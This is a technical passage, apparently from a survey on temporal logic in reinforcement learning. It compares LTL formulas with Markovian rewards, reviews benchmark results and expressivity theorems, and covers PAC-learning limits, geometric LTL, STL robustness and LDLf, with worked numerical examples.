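| GenZ-LTL | 100% | 84% | 70% |

GenZ-LTL scores 100% on the arm with the hand-written simplification and 45% without it. The simplification doesn't apply in the warehouse, so the 84% there is the score without it. SemLTL's result in the last column is surprising because its policy is given the whole task, yet it did no better than the methods that are given one step at a time. Evidently, an agent that has this information doesn't necessarily learn to use it.

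Guo and colleagues, who developed GenZ-LTL, produced one of the two benchmarks, and Jackermeier and colleagues, who developed StructLTL, produced the other. The benchmarks favour different methods, but their results are compatible. GenZ-LTL does best in both when its simplification applies and the next step can be planned without regard to later ones. StructLTL is the strongest general method in the arm and the warehouse, and the best of all the methods when the next step must be planned with later ones in mind.

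Most methods do worse when the agent has to learn more propositions. Jackermeier and colleagues tested this on a robot arm by adding propositions while keeping the test tasks the same. By 11 propositions, GCRL-LTL and the unsimplified GenZ-LTL had lost most of their success, and StructLTL fell sharply after 9. Only the simplified GenZ-LTL continued to perform well. The likely reason is that the agent must learn separately what each proposition corresponds to in its observations, and the simplification removes that work by turning every zone into "reach" or "avoid".

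Both benchmarks run entirely in simulation, and their goals are mostly coloured zones and letters. All six methods in the second benchmark also assume an accurate labelling function, which can use information about the simulated world that the agent's sensors may not provide. A success rate of 96% in the warehouse therefore measures how often the agent satisfied the formula when every proposition was labelled correctly.

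## The case for temporal logic over reward functions

Most of the methods described so far turn the formula into a reward at some stage, because the usual solution methods work with rewards. Why, then, write a formula first instead of writing the reward directly? Much of reinforcement learning is based on the assumption that a reward is enough. Richard Sutton stated this in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

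The argument for formulas has three premises: rewards do not carry over from one environment to another, some tasks have no Markovian reward, and formulas are easier to combine and check. Each premise is partly right, but the qualifications they need change the conclusion.

### When the environment changes

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) compares specifying behaviour to programming. The environment is the input, the reward function is the program and the policy is the output. A good program works on every input, but a reward function often needs new numbers when the environment changes. Choosing these numbers is easiest when everything that matters is measured in one unit, such as money or energy, and much harder when the designer must set a penalty for a scuffed wall or a dropped fork.

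In the main example, a robot in state s₀ has to reach a goal g without entering a bad state, such as one in which it bumps into a table. The robot has two actions available.

- a₁ takes the robot through a bad state b₁ for one step and then to the goal.
- a₂ takes the robot through a harmless state to the goal with probability 1 − p. With probability p the robot slips into another bad state, b₂, and stays there for ever.

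The intended task is to maximise the probability of reaching g without entering a bad state. That probability is 0 for a₁ and 1 − p for a₂, so a₂ is the right choice whenever p is below 1.

Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state. The return of a₁ is γ² − γr. Being stuck in b₂ costs γr + γ²r + γ³r + …, which adds up to γr/(1 − γ), so the return of a₂ is (1 − p)γ² − pγr/(1 − γ). Comparing the two, a₂ comes out ahead when

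r(1 − γ − p) > pγ(1 − γ).

If p is less than 1 − γ, this means r > pγ(1 − γ)/(1 − γ − p). If p is 1 − γ or more, the left side is zero or negative for every positive r, and no penalty works. The table gives the figures for γ = 0.8. "Time in bad states" is the expected number of steps spent in them, discounted like the rewards.

| Slip probability p | Time in bad states under a₁ | Time in bad states under a₂ | Penalty needed for a₂ to win |
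|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 | more than 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | more than 0.16 |
| 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.6 | more than 0.48 |
| 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.76 | more than 3.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | none works |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | none works |

The task depends only on whether the robot ever enters a bad state, whereas the return depends on how long it spends there. Once a₂ has at least as much expected time in bad states as a₁, raising the penalty lowers a₂'s return at least as much as a₁'s. Littman and colleagues note that a₂ does win at p = 0.3 if r is below −0.48. But a negative penalty is a bonus for bumping into things, so the robot would choose a₂ for the chance of getting stuck and collecting the bonus forever. Penalties work over an even narrower range of slip rates when the robot looks further ahead. With γ = 0.99, no penalty works unless the robot slips less than once in 100 attempts.

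In LTL the task is ¬b U g, where b is true in every bad state. A planner that maximises the probability of this formula chooses a₂ for every p below 1, and nobody has to retune anything. (One late sentence in the paper names a₁ as the resulting action, but the argument requires a₂.)

Littman and colleagues also used one formula in two small grid worlds, in a variant of LTL whose operators can expire at random. Without the expiry, the formula is (¬blue U red) ∧ F(red ∧ F green). In one grid, the agent went to the red cell and then to the green one. In the other, a partial wall of blue cells stood between red and green. The agent went round the wall to reach red, then straight through it to reach green, because the formula forbids blue only until the agent has reached red. The same formula produced sensible but quite different routes. A plain reward function would need positive values on both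 red and green, and the agent might then settle at either.

The two-action example shows only that a uniform penalty for bad states doesn't carry over. It doesn't show that the task has no reward, although Littman and colleagues describe it that way. The designer can penalise bad states differently. With a penalty of 1 in b₁ and none in b₂, a₁ has a return of 0.64 − 0.8 = −0.16, while a₂ never falls below 0, so a₂ has the higher return at every slip probability. This is an ordinary Markovian reward, but the designer has to know which bad state lies on which path, and these penalties would be wrong in a building where the robot could walk into b₂ deliberately.

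The formula also depends on the environment. It carries over only if someone supplies a labelling function for each new environment that identifies the bad states and the goal state.

### Tasks that have no Markovian reward

Whether some tasks have no reward even in a single, fully known environment is the subject of Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and wants to convey it to a learner, Bob, through a reward. Alice's task can take three forms:

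- a set of acceptable policies;
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning runs of a fixed number of states and actions.

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same value at the start state and every other policy has a lower value. A looser standard lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. A reward expresses an ordering of policies if their values follow that order, and an ordering of trajectories if their returns do. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markovian reward can express.

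One of them is "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is the robot's position. There are four acceptable policies, one for each direction. If a reward function makes always going north and always going east both optimal, then both actions are optimal in every cell, so a robot that zigzags between them is optimal too. A summary by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), also titled *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, gives a more natural version, in which a robot may circle an obstacle clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its position.

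The other example resembles the logical operation XOR, "one or the other but not both". There are two states with two actions each, and the robot must use a different action in each state. Think of a robot that stocks two rooms and has to leave towels in one and soap in the other, in either arrangement. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first room, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards in the second. If the robot visits each room once, the four possible runs earn:

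- acceptable: x₁ + γy₂ and x₂ + γy₁;
- unacceptable: x₁ + γy₁ and x₂ + γy₂.

Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable runs can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues add that changing γ or where the actions lead does not help.

Formulas can easily express both tasks if the propositions record the robot's actions. For example, the direction task is G north ∨ G east ∨ G south ∨ G west.

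Abel and colleagues also found an efficient test for whether any reward function can express a given task in a given environment. For each policy, a program computes the expected discounted number of times the robot takes each action in each state. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding unknown reward, so ranking one policy above another gives a linear inequality in the rewards. A linear-programming solver then looks for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible margin. If the margin is positive, those rewards express the task, and otherwise no reward function can.

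For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because a series of single-state improvements can turn any unacceptable policy into an optimal one, and the series must pass through a neighbour before it enters the acceptable set. The test takes polynomial time if rewards can be any number. If the designer must choose rewards from a fixed, finite list, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

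Abel and colleagues ran this test on small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express, and the share that a reward could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. The failures therefore extend beyond a few hand-picked puzzles. But people don't choose tasks by drawing policies at random, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary request would fail.

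In a second experiment, a learner moved around a 4 × 3 grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The designer specified two very cautious policies as acceptable. Under both, a learner next to the fire steers in a safe direction and waits for a slip to carry it forward. The solver found a reward for this set, and a learner trained on that reward soon matched one of the two policies. The usual reward, 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour.

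### One reward for several environments

Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. In their proof, the robot starts in s₀ and lands in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. The task is to take action a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. In one environment, a₁ keeps the robot where it is and a₂ moves it to the other state. The right behaviour therefore ends in s₁, and a reward of 1 in s₁ and −1 in s₂ works. In the other environment, the actions have the opposite effects, so the right behaviour ends in s₂ and the rewards must be reversed.

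The proof allows only rewards on states, which weakens its support for the claim that rewards don't carry over between environments. A reward of 1 for the right action in s₁ or s₂, and −1 for the wrong one, works in both environments, though Abel and colleagues suspect that other tasks cause the same trouble for rewards on actions. Like a reward on states, a formula about places can't favour the right behaviour in both environments, because the right behaviour in one produces exactly the same traces as the opposite behaviour in the other.

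### Why these tasks fail

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markovian reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories. Four of their conditions come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

- completeness: any two lotteries are comparable, if only as equally good;
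- transitivity: preferences do not run in circles;
- independence: mixing the same third option into two lotteries does not change which is better;
- continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function u, and the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. A reward then exists too, but it may depend on the whole history. For a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. In terms of u, if t is one step of experience and t·A means t followed by A, it is

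u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)), with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

An earlier step may weaken a preference about what comes next, but it must not create or reverse one. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when a Markovian reward represents them, with a discount factor that can vary from step to step. They also formalized the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

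The towels and soap task violates the fifth condition because the robot's preference reverses. After leaving towels in the first room, the robot should prefer to leave soap in the second, and after leaving soap it should prefer towels. In the coffee errand, visiting the kitchen creates a preference that did not exist before, which also violates the condition. Let t be a visit to the kitchen, A a step into the office and B a step into the corridor. Without t, A and B are equally useless, so the difference in their value is 0. After t, A should be better than B, but every multiple of 0 is still 0.

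Adding information to the state solves the problem, as it did for the coffee errand. Bowling and colleagues point out that a later paper by Abel and others resolves the XOR case this way.

The premise also fails if a task is defined as a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward for such a task: 1 whenever the robot takes the action that the policy prescribes, and −1 otherwise. But to write this reward, a designer must already know what the robot should do in every state, which leaves the planner nothing to work out. Skalse and Abate (2024) accept the construction in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, but add that the planner seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a useful reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

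### Several objectives, and risk

Skalse and Abate apply this stricter standard, the ranking of all policies, to tasks with several objectives, where each objective has its own reward and a rule combines them into one ranking. They prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce that ranking only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards can.

Suppose a robot delivers coffee and post, and the designer wants whichever service does worse to do as well as possible. One policy scores 4 for coffee and 0 for post, another scores 0 and 4, and a third scores 2 and 2. The designer prefers the third. With weights w₁ and w₂, the policies score 4w₁, 4w₂ and 2w₁ + 2w₂. The last number is the average of the other two, so the balanced policy can never be the sole winner. Apart from trivial cases, the same goes for:

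- strict priorities, where post matters only between policies that do equally well on coffee;
- counting how many objectives reach their thresholds;
- maximising one objective once another has reached a minimum.

The other result concerns risk. Someone may prefer a certain payoff of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a function that flattens out as payoffs grow, such as the square root. The certain payoff then scores 2.24, and the gamble scores 1.66 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer can't build the same caution into a new reward if γ is at least 0.5 and the new reward has to rank all conceivable trajectories as the old one did. Under these conditions, the new returns can only be the old ones multiplied by a positive constant, with another constant added, which leaves the choice between gambles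 unchanged. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the robot has already earned, which the current state doesn't record.

They mention an exception for environments that branch like a tree and never return to an earlier state. There the designer can choose the rewards to give any returns, but has to know the environment in detail, and the reward would not work elsewhere. (They also study "modal" tasks, which concern what the robot could still do.)

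These limits on Markovian rewards do not show that LTL is better. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating objectives by the rankings of policies that each can produce. They found that LTL and Markovian rewards can each produce some rankings that the other can't. For example, in a world without chance, a policy without randomness produces exactly one trace, and an LTL formula is either true or false of it, so LTL cannot rank three such policies as good, better and best. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism in their comparison is both highly expressive and easy to optimise.

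### Combining and checking

The third premise is that formulas combine more predictably than rewards. If φ and ψ are formulas, φ ∧ ψ is true of exactly the traces that satisfy both. Adding two rewards does not similarly require the robot to meet both goals, because it can accept less of one reward to get more of the other.

Suppose the robot has its coffee and earns 10 for reaching the office, with γ = 0.9. The short route takes three steps and crosses the lab at the second. The detour takes six. If the designer adds a penalty of 3 for entering the lab, the short route is worth 7.29 − 2.43 = 4.86 and the detour is worth 5.31, so the robot stays out. Then someone locks a door, and the detour grows to ten steps. It is now worth 3.49, so the robot goes through the lab. The designer wanted the robot to bring the coffee and stay out of the lab, but with these rewards it stays out only if the detour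 is short enough. Adding G ¬l to the formula rules out entering the lab however long the detour is.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives another example of a bonus that changes the task. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours also rewards herself each time she beats the previous day's time. Without a matching penalty for getting slower, her best strategy is to repeatedly slow down and then improve.

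Goals stated as rewards can be composed too, under a few assumptions. Abel and Ho point to work by Tasse and colleagues that defines "and", "or" and "not" for such goals. They also describe a pitfall in combining finished behaviours, which affects every language for goals. A rat might want a large piece of cheese and a small blue one, or the large piece and a small pink one. The best route for each goal bends towards its small piece, but the average of the two routes leads straight to the large piece and misses both small ones. The designer therefore has to combine the goals before planning.

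The stronger half of the premise is that formulas can be checked. A program can determine whether a complete run of the coffee errand satisfied the formula. A return of 4.86 doesn't show whether the run met the requirements, and somebody has to work out that it includes a trip through the lab. A program can also check formulas before the robot moves, for example to see whether two requirements conflict. It would immediately show that a robot starting at a charging dock in the office cannot satisfy ¬o U k.

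But much of this checking can be done for rewards too. The test by Abel and colleagues determines whether any reward fits a task, and a reward machine is an automaton that a program can inspect. With either kind of goal, the checks compare behaviour with the stated goal, or one stated goal with another, and none of them uses the intended task.

### A defence of rewards

A defender of reward functions can point out that Littman's two-action example needs only one bit of memory. Suppose the state records whether the robot has entered a bad state, and the robot gets a reward of 1 at the goal only if it hasn't. Then a₁ has a return of 0 and a₂ has an expected return of (1 − p)γ², so a₂ is better for every p below 1, even with no penalty for entering a bad state.

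Littman and colleagues' own method uses this repair. They describe the effect as a penalty for the first bad state and none for later ones. That alone would not be enough, because if the robot still collected its reward at the goal after entering a bad state, the penalty would have to exceed pγ/(1 − p), which is 0.34 at p = 0.3 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The repair does not depend on the slip probability because a single bad state forfeits the reward at the goal.

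Adding memory also lets rewards express the tasks in the other examples. The robot that stocks rooms has to remember what it left in the first one, and the robot in the grid has to remember the direction of its first move. A supporter of LTL can reply that this memory is just the automaton's half of the product, and that the point of writing a formula is to let an algorithm find it. That is a good reason to use formulas, but a supporter who gives it concedes that rewards can express the tasks.

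The defender next argues that a formula is already a kind of reward. If each complete trace scores 1 when it satisfies the formula and 0 when it doesn't, a policy's expected score is its probability of satisfying the formula. A planner that maximises this probability is therefore maximising an expected reward, though that reward depends on the history.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the reward hypothesis excludes goals involving values that nobody can compare. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. Switching to LTL does not avoid this problem, because the probability of satisfying an LTL formula also ranks every pair of policies.

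Converting the formula into ordinary discounted rewards can still change which behaviour is preferred. Suppose a careful route always reaches the goal in five steps, and a quick one reaches it in two steps but fails 30% of the time. The careful route is better under F g because it is more likely to reach the goal. But with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor γ of 0.8, the quick route has the higher expected return, 0.45 against 0.33. For tasks that end, setting γ to 1 removes the discrepancy.

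The gap is wider for tasks that never end. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that reward machines cannot express requirements on infinite sequences as LTL can. Subramani and colleagues trace one difference to continuity: a tiny change in a policy changes its discounted return only slightly, but it can change the probability of satisfying a formula from 1 to 0. A robot that wanders into the lab with a probability of one in a million at each step will almost surely enter it during an endless run, so it satisfies G ¬l with probability 0. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for the first entry, its expected discounted penalty is about 0.0001.

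Rewards have their clearest advantage in handling trade-offs. Bowling and colleagues describe an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A weighted sum gives the planner a way to decide between a slightly later arrival and a slightly riskier turn. A single formula can only set limits, and it treats all behaviours within them as equally successful. It also can't rank behaviours when none can satisfy it. Suppose the only way from the kitchen to the office leads through the lab. Every policy then has probability 0 of satisfying F(k ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬l, so the formula gives the planner no reason to prefer waiting in the corridor to driving round the lab all day.

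The two approaches can be combined, and they started out that way. In the 1996 scheme of Bacchus and colleagues, the designer attaches a number to each of several formulas, and the robot's reward is the sum of the numbers for the formulas that are true. An ordinary Markovian reward is the special case in which the formulas contain no temporal operators. The scheme can express both dependence on history and trade-offs. However, someone again has to decide how large the penalty for a scuffed wall should be, which is the difficulty Littman and colleagues started from.

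### Where to write the task down

Once the state includes enough memory, formulas can express very little that rewards cannot. Rewards can then express the examples of Littman and of Abel, and they are better than formulas at trade-offs. The remaining case for temporal logic is about where a person should write the task down.

A reward function usually has to define both the task and the signal that will get a learner to do it. Abel and colleagues separate the two and suggest using reward only as the signal. Littman and colleagues similarly consider rewards an excellent way to control an agent but a poor way to specify behaviour across environments, and they want a layer in between. Abel and Ho borrow terms from linguistics, calling rewards the form of a goal and preferences between policies its meaning. Many forms can share a meaning, so a designer can write the goal in whichever form is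 easiest to get right and let a program produce the form that is easiest to optimise.

On this view, the designer writes ¬b U g once. For each new building, someone supplies the labels for b and g, and a program adds the memory and sets the rewards. The case for temporal logic is strongest when a task has a definite condition for success and robots must perform it in many places. It is weak for a single, familiar environment where everything that matters already has a price, such as a warehouse whose operator wants to save electricity.

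Instead of LTL, a designer could use a reward machine for this layer, or list acceptable policies as Abel and colleagues do. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* contrasts LTL, which states what should happen, with reward machines, which specify how to reward the robot, and calls LTL more concise and intuitive. But none of the papers discussed here tested whether people state their tasks more accurately in formulas than in rewards. A formula that carries over perfectly to a new building also carries over its mistakes. In any building with a kitchen and an office, a robot can satisfy F(k ∧ F o) by visiting the kitchen and then the office, with or without coffee.

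## What temporal logic cannot express and cannot guarantee

Even when a formula states the intended task exactly, a robot that learns by trial and error may have no guarantee of learning to satisfy it, however many trials it gets. Other tasks have no LTL formula at all, including some that are easy to state in English.

### Learning from a finite number of trials

A planner given the transition probabilities of an MDP can compute the best policy for any LTL formula, but a learner has to estimate them from trials. The usual standard for a learner is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Given a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ, the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because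 the learner isn't given them. Some algorithms meet this standard for discounted rewards.

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that a learning algorithm can meet the probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee for an LTL formula only if the formula is finitary, meaning that, for some fixed number H, the first H positions of any trace settle whether the formula is true. For example, a ∧ X a is finitary, with H = 2, but F a and G a are not. The coffee errand is not finitary either, since a robot that has idled in the corridor for any number of steps may still deliver the coffee or fail to.

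The argument about F h, "eventually h", uses two small worlds. In both, the robot starts in state g and has two actions. One leads to h with probability p, and the other leads to a dead end q with probability p. Otherwise the robot stays in g. The worlds differ only in which action leads to h and which leads to q. In either world, a robot that keeps repeating the right action reaches h with probability 1.

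Until the robot has left g, its experience is the same in both worlds. The probability that it leaves at least once in N trials is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, even if it can restart from g whenever it likes. For p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this bound is 63%. If p is one in a million, the robot has at most a 0.1% chance of learning anything in the same 1,000 trials, and otherwise it can only guess. It also can't hedge, because any policy's probabilities of reaching h in the two worlds add up to 1, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other.

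Yang and colleagues derive from this that N must be at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p). With δ = 0.1, that means 161 trials for p = 0.01, 1,609 for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. The bound grows without limit as p shrinks, so no number of trials chosen in advance is enough for every world.

The same pair of worlds rules out a guarantee for G ¬q. To prove the general theorem, Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary formula has a trace on which the verdict can still change at any time, and they build a similar pair of worlds around that trace. They also ran existing algorithms on the F h example with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of trials needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

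This result concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the high success rates in the benchmarks described earlier. A learner may well have found an excellent policy after 10,000 trials, but those trials can't establish that it has unless the user knows something else about the environment.

### What it takes to get a guarantee

The simplest way to make a guarantee possible is to add a deadline, because a goal such as "deliver the coffee within 300 steps" is finitary. Plain LTL is clumsy for such tasks (Yang and colleagues note that "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms), but other notations are shorter. Switching to LTLf is not enough, because a finite trace can still be arbitrarily long. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that an LTLf goal amounts to reaching a target set of states. Without a time limit,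 this is the same kind of goal as F h.

Another way around the problem is to know something about the environment. The most common assumption is a known lower limit, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. If p_min is 0.001 in the two worlds above, 2,302 trials give the robot at least a 90% chance of leaving g.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, instead assume a known "recurrence time". Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, a robot in a finite world eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The recurrence time is the number of steps by which it has very probably visited every state in such a set twice, whichever of these policies it follows. Given this number, their algorithm works for all of LTL with a polynomial number of samples. It treats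 any action it has rarely tried as if it led straight to success, so the policy that looks best keeps exploring. A designer who knows only p_min can calculate an upper limit on the recurrence time, but it can be enormous. For ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 600 billion steps.

A different kind of guarantee covers performance during learning. In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) measure how far each policy's chance of success falls short of the best possible, and add up these shortfalls over all trials so far. For reach-avoid tasks, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so the average shortfall tends to zero. The method extends to all of LTL once the robot knows which transitions are possible. It assumes that p_min is known and that the robot returns to the starting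 state for each trial.

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) considers a robot that faces an opponent. It assumes a known limit L on the expected time to reach the target when the robot plays its best reply to the opponent. The formula sets no deadline, but this assumption lets the learner ignore everything after 2(L + 1)/ε steps, which changes the probability of success by at most ε/2. With L = 20 and ε = 0.1, the cut-off is 420 steps.

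Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm needs no such knowledge, but its guarantee holds only in the limit. It works in stages. At stage k it guesses that p_min is 1/2^k and sets both the tolerance and the failure rate to 1/2^k. If the true p_min is 0.001, the guess is low enough from stage 10 onwards. The tolerance eventually falls below the gap between the best policies and the next best, after which any policy within the tolerance must be optimal. Because the failure rates have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, so every policy after some stage is exactly optimal. But that stage depends on p_min and on the gap between policies, so a user who knows neither can't tell whether the algorithm has reached it.

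Even checking a finished policy, without having to learn one, can be difficult. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies how to prove from samples that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1. Such a proof gives each state a number V(s) ≥ 0 that falls, on average, by at least a fixed positive amount at every step outside the target. The expected number of steps to the target, if finite, is one such V. If a stuck door opens with probability p at each try, this number is 1/p in front of the door, but if the door is locked, no such V exists. After any number of failed tries, the door could still be either stuck or locked.

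Akshay and colleagues prove that no sample size that depends only on the size of the problem and δ is enough to find such a proof, or to check a proposed one. If p_min is known, a learner can find a proof. In their experiments, the proofs often held even when the learner's model was less accurate than the theorem requires.

### Operators that expire

The remaining option is to change what the formulas mean. Littman and colleagues introduced geometric LTL, which gives each temporal operator a fixed probability θ of expiring at every step. F[θ] g is true if g happens before the operator expires, and G[θ] g is true if g holds until the operator expires. A trace therefore satisfies a formula with some probability, whereas in LTL it either satisfies the formula or does not.

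Littman and colleagues illustrate the benefit with G g in a world where the robot starts in a good state and each action has a probability e, possibly zero, of taking it out permanently. The robot satisfies G g with probability 1 if e is 0, but with probability 0 if e is even slightly larger, as with the robot that occasionally wanders into the lab. No finite number of trials can distinguish these cases. Under G[θ] g, the probability of success is θ/(θ + e − θe). With θ = 0.01, this is 1 for e = 0, 0.9999 for e = 0.000001 and 0.91 for e = 0.001, so a small error in estimating e causes only a small error in the result.

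Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, found a general condition behind this. A learner can have a PAC guarantee if, for every ε, there is some H such that any two traces with the same first H positions have scores within ε of each other. A score that is always 0 or 1 can meet this condition only if the formula is finitary. Discounted reward machines meet it, and so does geometric LTL, with

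H = log ε / log(1 − θ₁θ₂…),

where the θs belong to the operators in the formula. For ε = 0.01 and a single operator with θ = 0.01, H is 459 steps. With two such operators it is about 46,000.

Under the new meaning, a trace that reaches g after t steps satisfies F[θ] g with probability (1 − θ)^t, which is exactly the discounted return for a reward of 1 at g with γ = 1 − θ. With θ = 0.2, the quick, unreliable route to the goal therefore scores higher than the careful one, just as it did with discounted rewards. Geometric LTL also weakens prohibitions. With θ = 0.01, a robot that stays out of the lab for 50 steps and then drives in still satisfies G[θ] ¬l with a probability of 39%. Somebody has to choose θ, and a smaller value brings the meaning closer to LTL but increases H.

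Several other methods convert LTL into rewards with adjustable discount factors and recover the formula's original meaning as the factors approach 1. Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that one of the resulting objectives is PAC-learnable for any fixed discount factors, and noted that the same proof works for the others. But the discount factors needed to make the best policy for the rewards also the best for the formula depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

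### Scores for near misses

Geometric LTL grades a trace by time, but it has no measure of distance. A robot that stops a metre short of the office and one that never leaves its dock both fail F o completely. STL's robustness score can separate them. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives the rules for combining scores. The score of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the scores of φ and ψ, and the score of "φ or ψ" is the larger. For φ U ψ, each moment in the allowed interval has a value, which is the smaller of ψ's score at that moment and φ's lowest score up to then. The score of φ U ψ is the largest of these values.

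Suppose the robot must finish within 1 metre of a desk, with the coffee at 60 °C or more. The table gives the robustness of four runs, first with distances in metres and then in centimetres.

| Run | Distance from desk | Coffee | Robustness (metres) | Robustness (centimetres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m | 60.5 °C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 m | 70 °C | 0.4 | 10 |
| C | 1.1 m | 70 °C | −0.1 | −10 |
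| D | 9 m | 70 °C | −8 | −800 |

C and D both fail, and the score correctly ranks the near miss above the distant one. But whether A is better than B depends on the unit of length. In metres, B's smallest margin is 0.4, for its distance from the desk. In centimetres that margin becomes 40, and the temperature margin determines the score instead. A designer can rescale the two conditions, but must then decide how many degrees should count as much as a centimetre. Littman and colleagues objected to reward functions because they require this kind of weighting.

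A planner that maximises average robustness may also choose a policy that fails more often. Suppose one policy always scores 0.1, so it always satisfies the formula. Another has a 90% chance of scoring 1 and a 10% chance of scoring −1. The planner chooses the second policy because its average is 0.8, even though it violates the formula 10% of the time.

Robustness is also hard to use as a step-by-step reward, because it is computed over the whole run. Partway through, a monitor can give only a range for the final score. If the robot must stay within 10 metres of a router for 300 seconds and its greatest distance in the first 10 seconds was 6 metres, its final score will be at most 4 but could still be far below zero. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues observe that for formulas covering a whole run, the current value is a poor guide to the final result.

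They therefore use STL mainly for short events, such as keeping a safe distance over a brief window, and these events move a reward machine from one state to the next. Several machines can run in parallel, and the total reward is a weighted sum of their rewards. They also use STL formulas to detect when the robot is stuck in an unproductive habit, and then end the run. This is a sensible way to train a robot, but the designer is again choosing weights and working around the learner's tendency to settle for a mediocre solution.

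### Every second step

LTL cannot express some tasks, even though every run of the robot either satisfies them or does not. Suppose a robot must photograph a gauge at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and may do anything at the positions in between. Let p mean "the robot is photographing the gauge". The obvious formula, p ∧ G(p → XX p), is too strict. It requires p at every even position, but if the robot also takes a photograph at position 1, the formula then requires one at every later odd position, which the task does not.

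No other LTL formula works either, as Pierre Wolper proved in the early 1980s. He considered traces in which p is true everywhere except at one position, and showed that a formula with n *next* operators has the same truth value on all such traces where the exception comes after position n. Missing the photograph at position 100 breaks the rule and missing it at position 101 does not, but a formula with fewer than 100 *next* operators has the same truth value on both traces. A formula with more operators fails in the same way at later positions.

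An automaton can check the rule easily, since it needs to remember only whether the position is odd or even and whether the robot has already missed a photograph. LTL therefore covers only part of what automata can check. Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which De Giacomo and Vardi introduced alongside their study of LTLf, covers the rest for tasks that end. Its operators contain regular expressions, which are patterns that a stretch of the trace can match:

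- ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch starting here matches ρ and ends at a position where φ is true;
- [ρ]φ is true if φ is true at the end of every stretch starting here that matches ρ.

The gauge task is written [(true ; true)*] p. Each "true" matches any single step, the semicolon means "followed by", and the star allows any number of repetitions, including none. The expression matches any stretch with an even number of steps, so p must be true at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and can be true or false at the others. The familiar operators F φ and G φ are the special cases ⟨true*⟩φ and [true*]φ.

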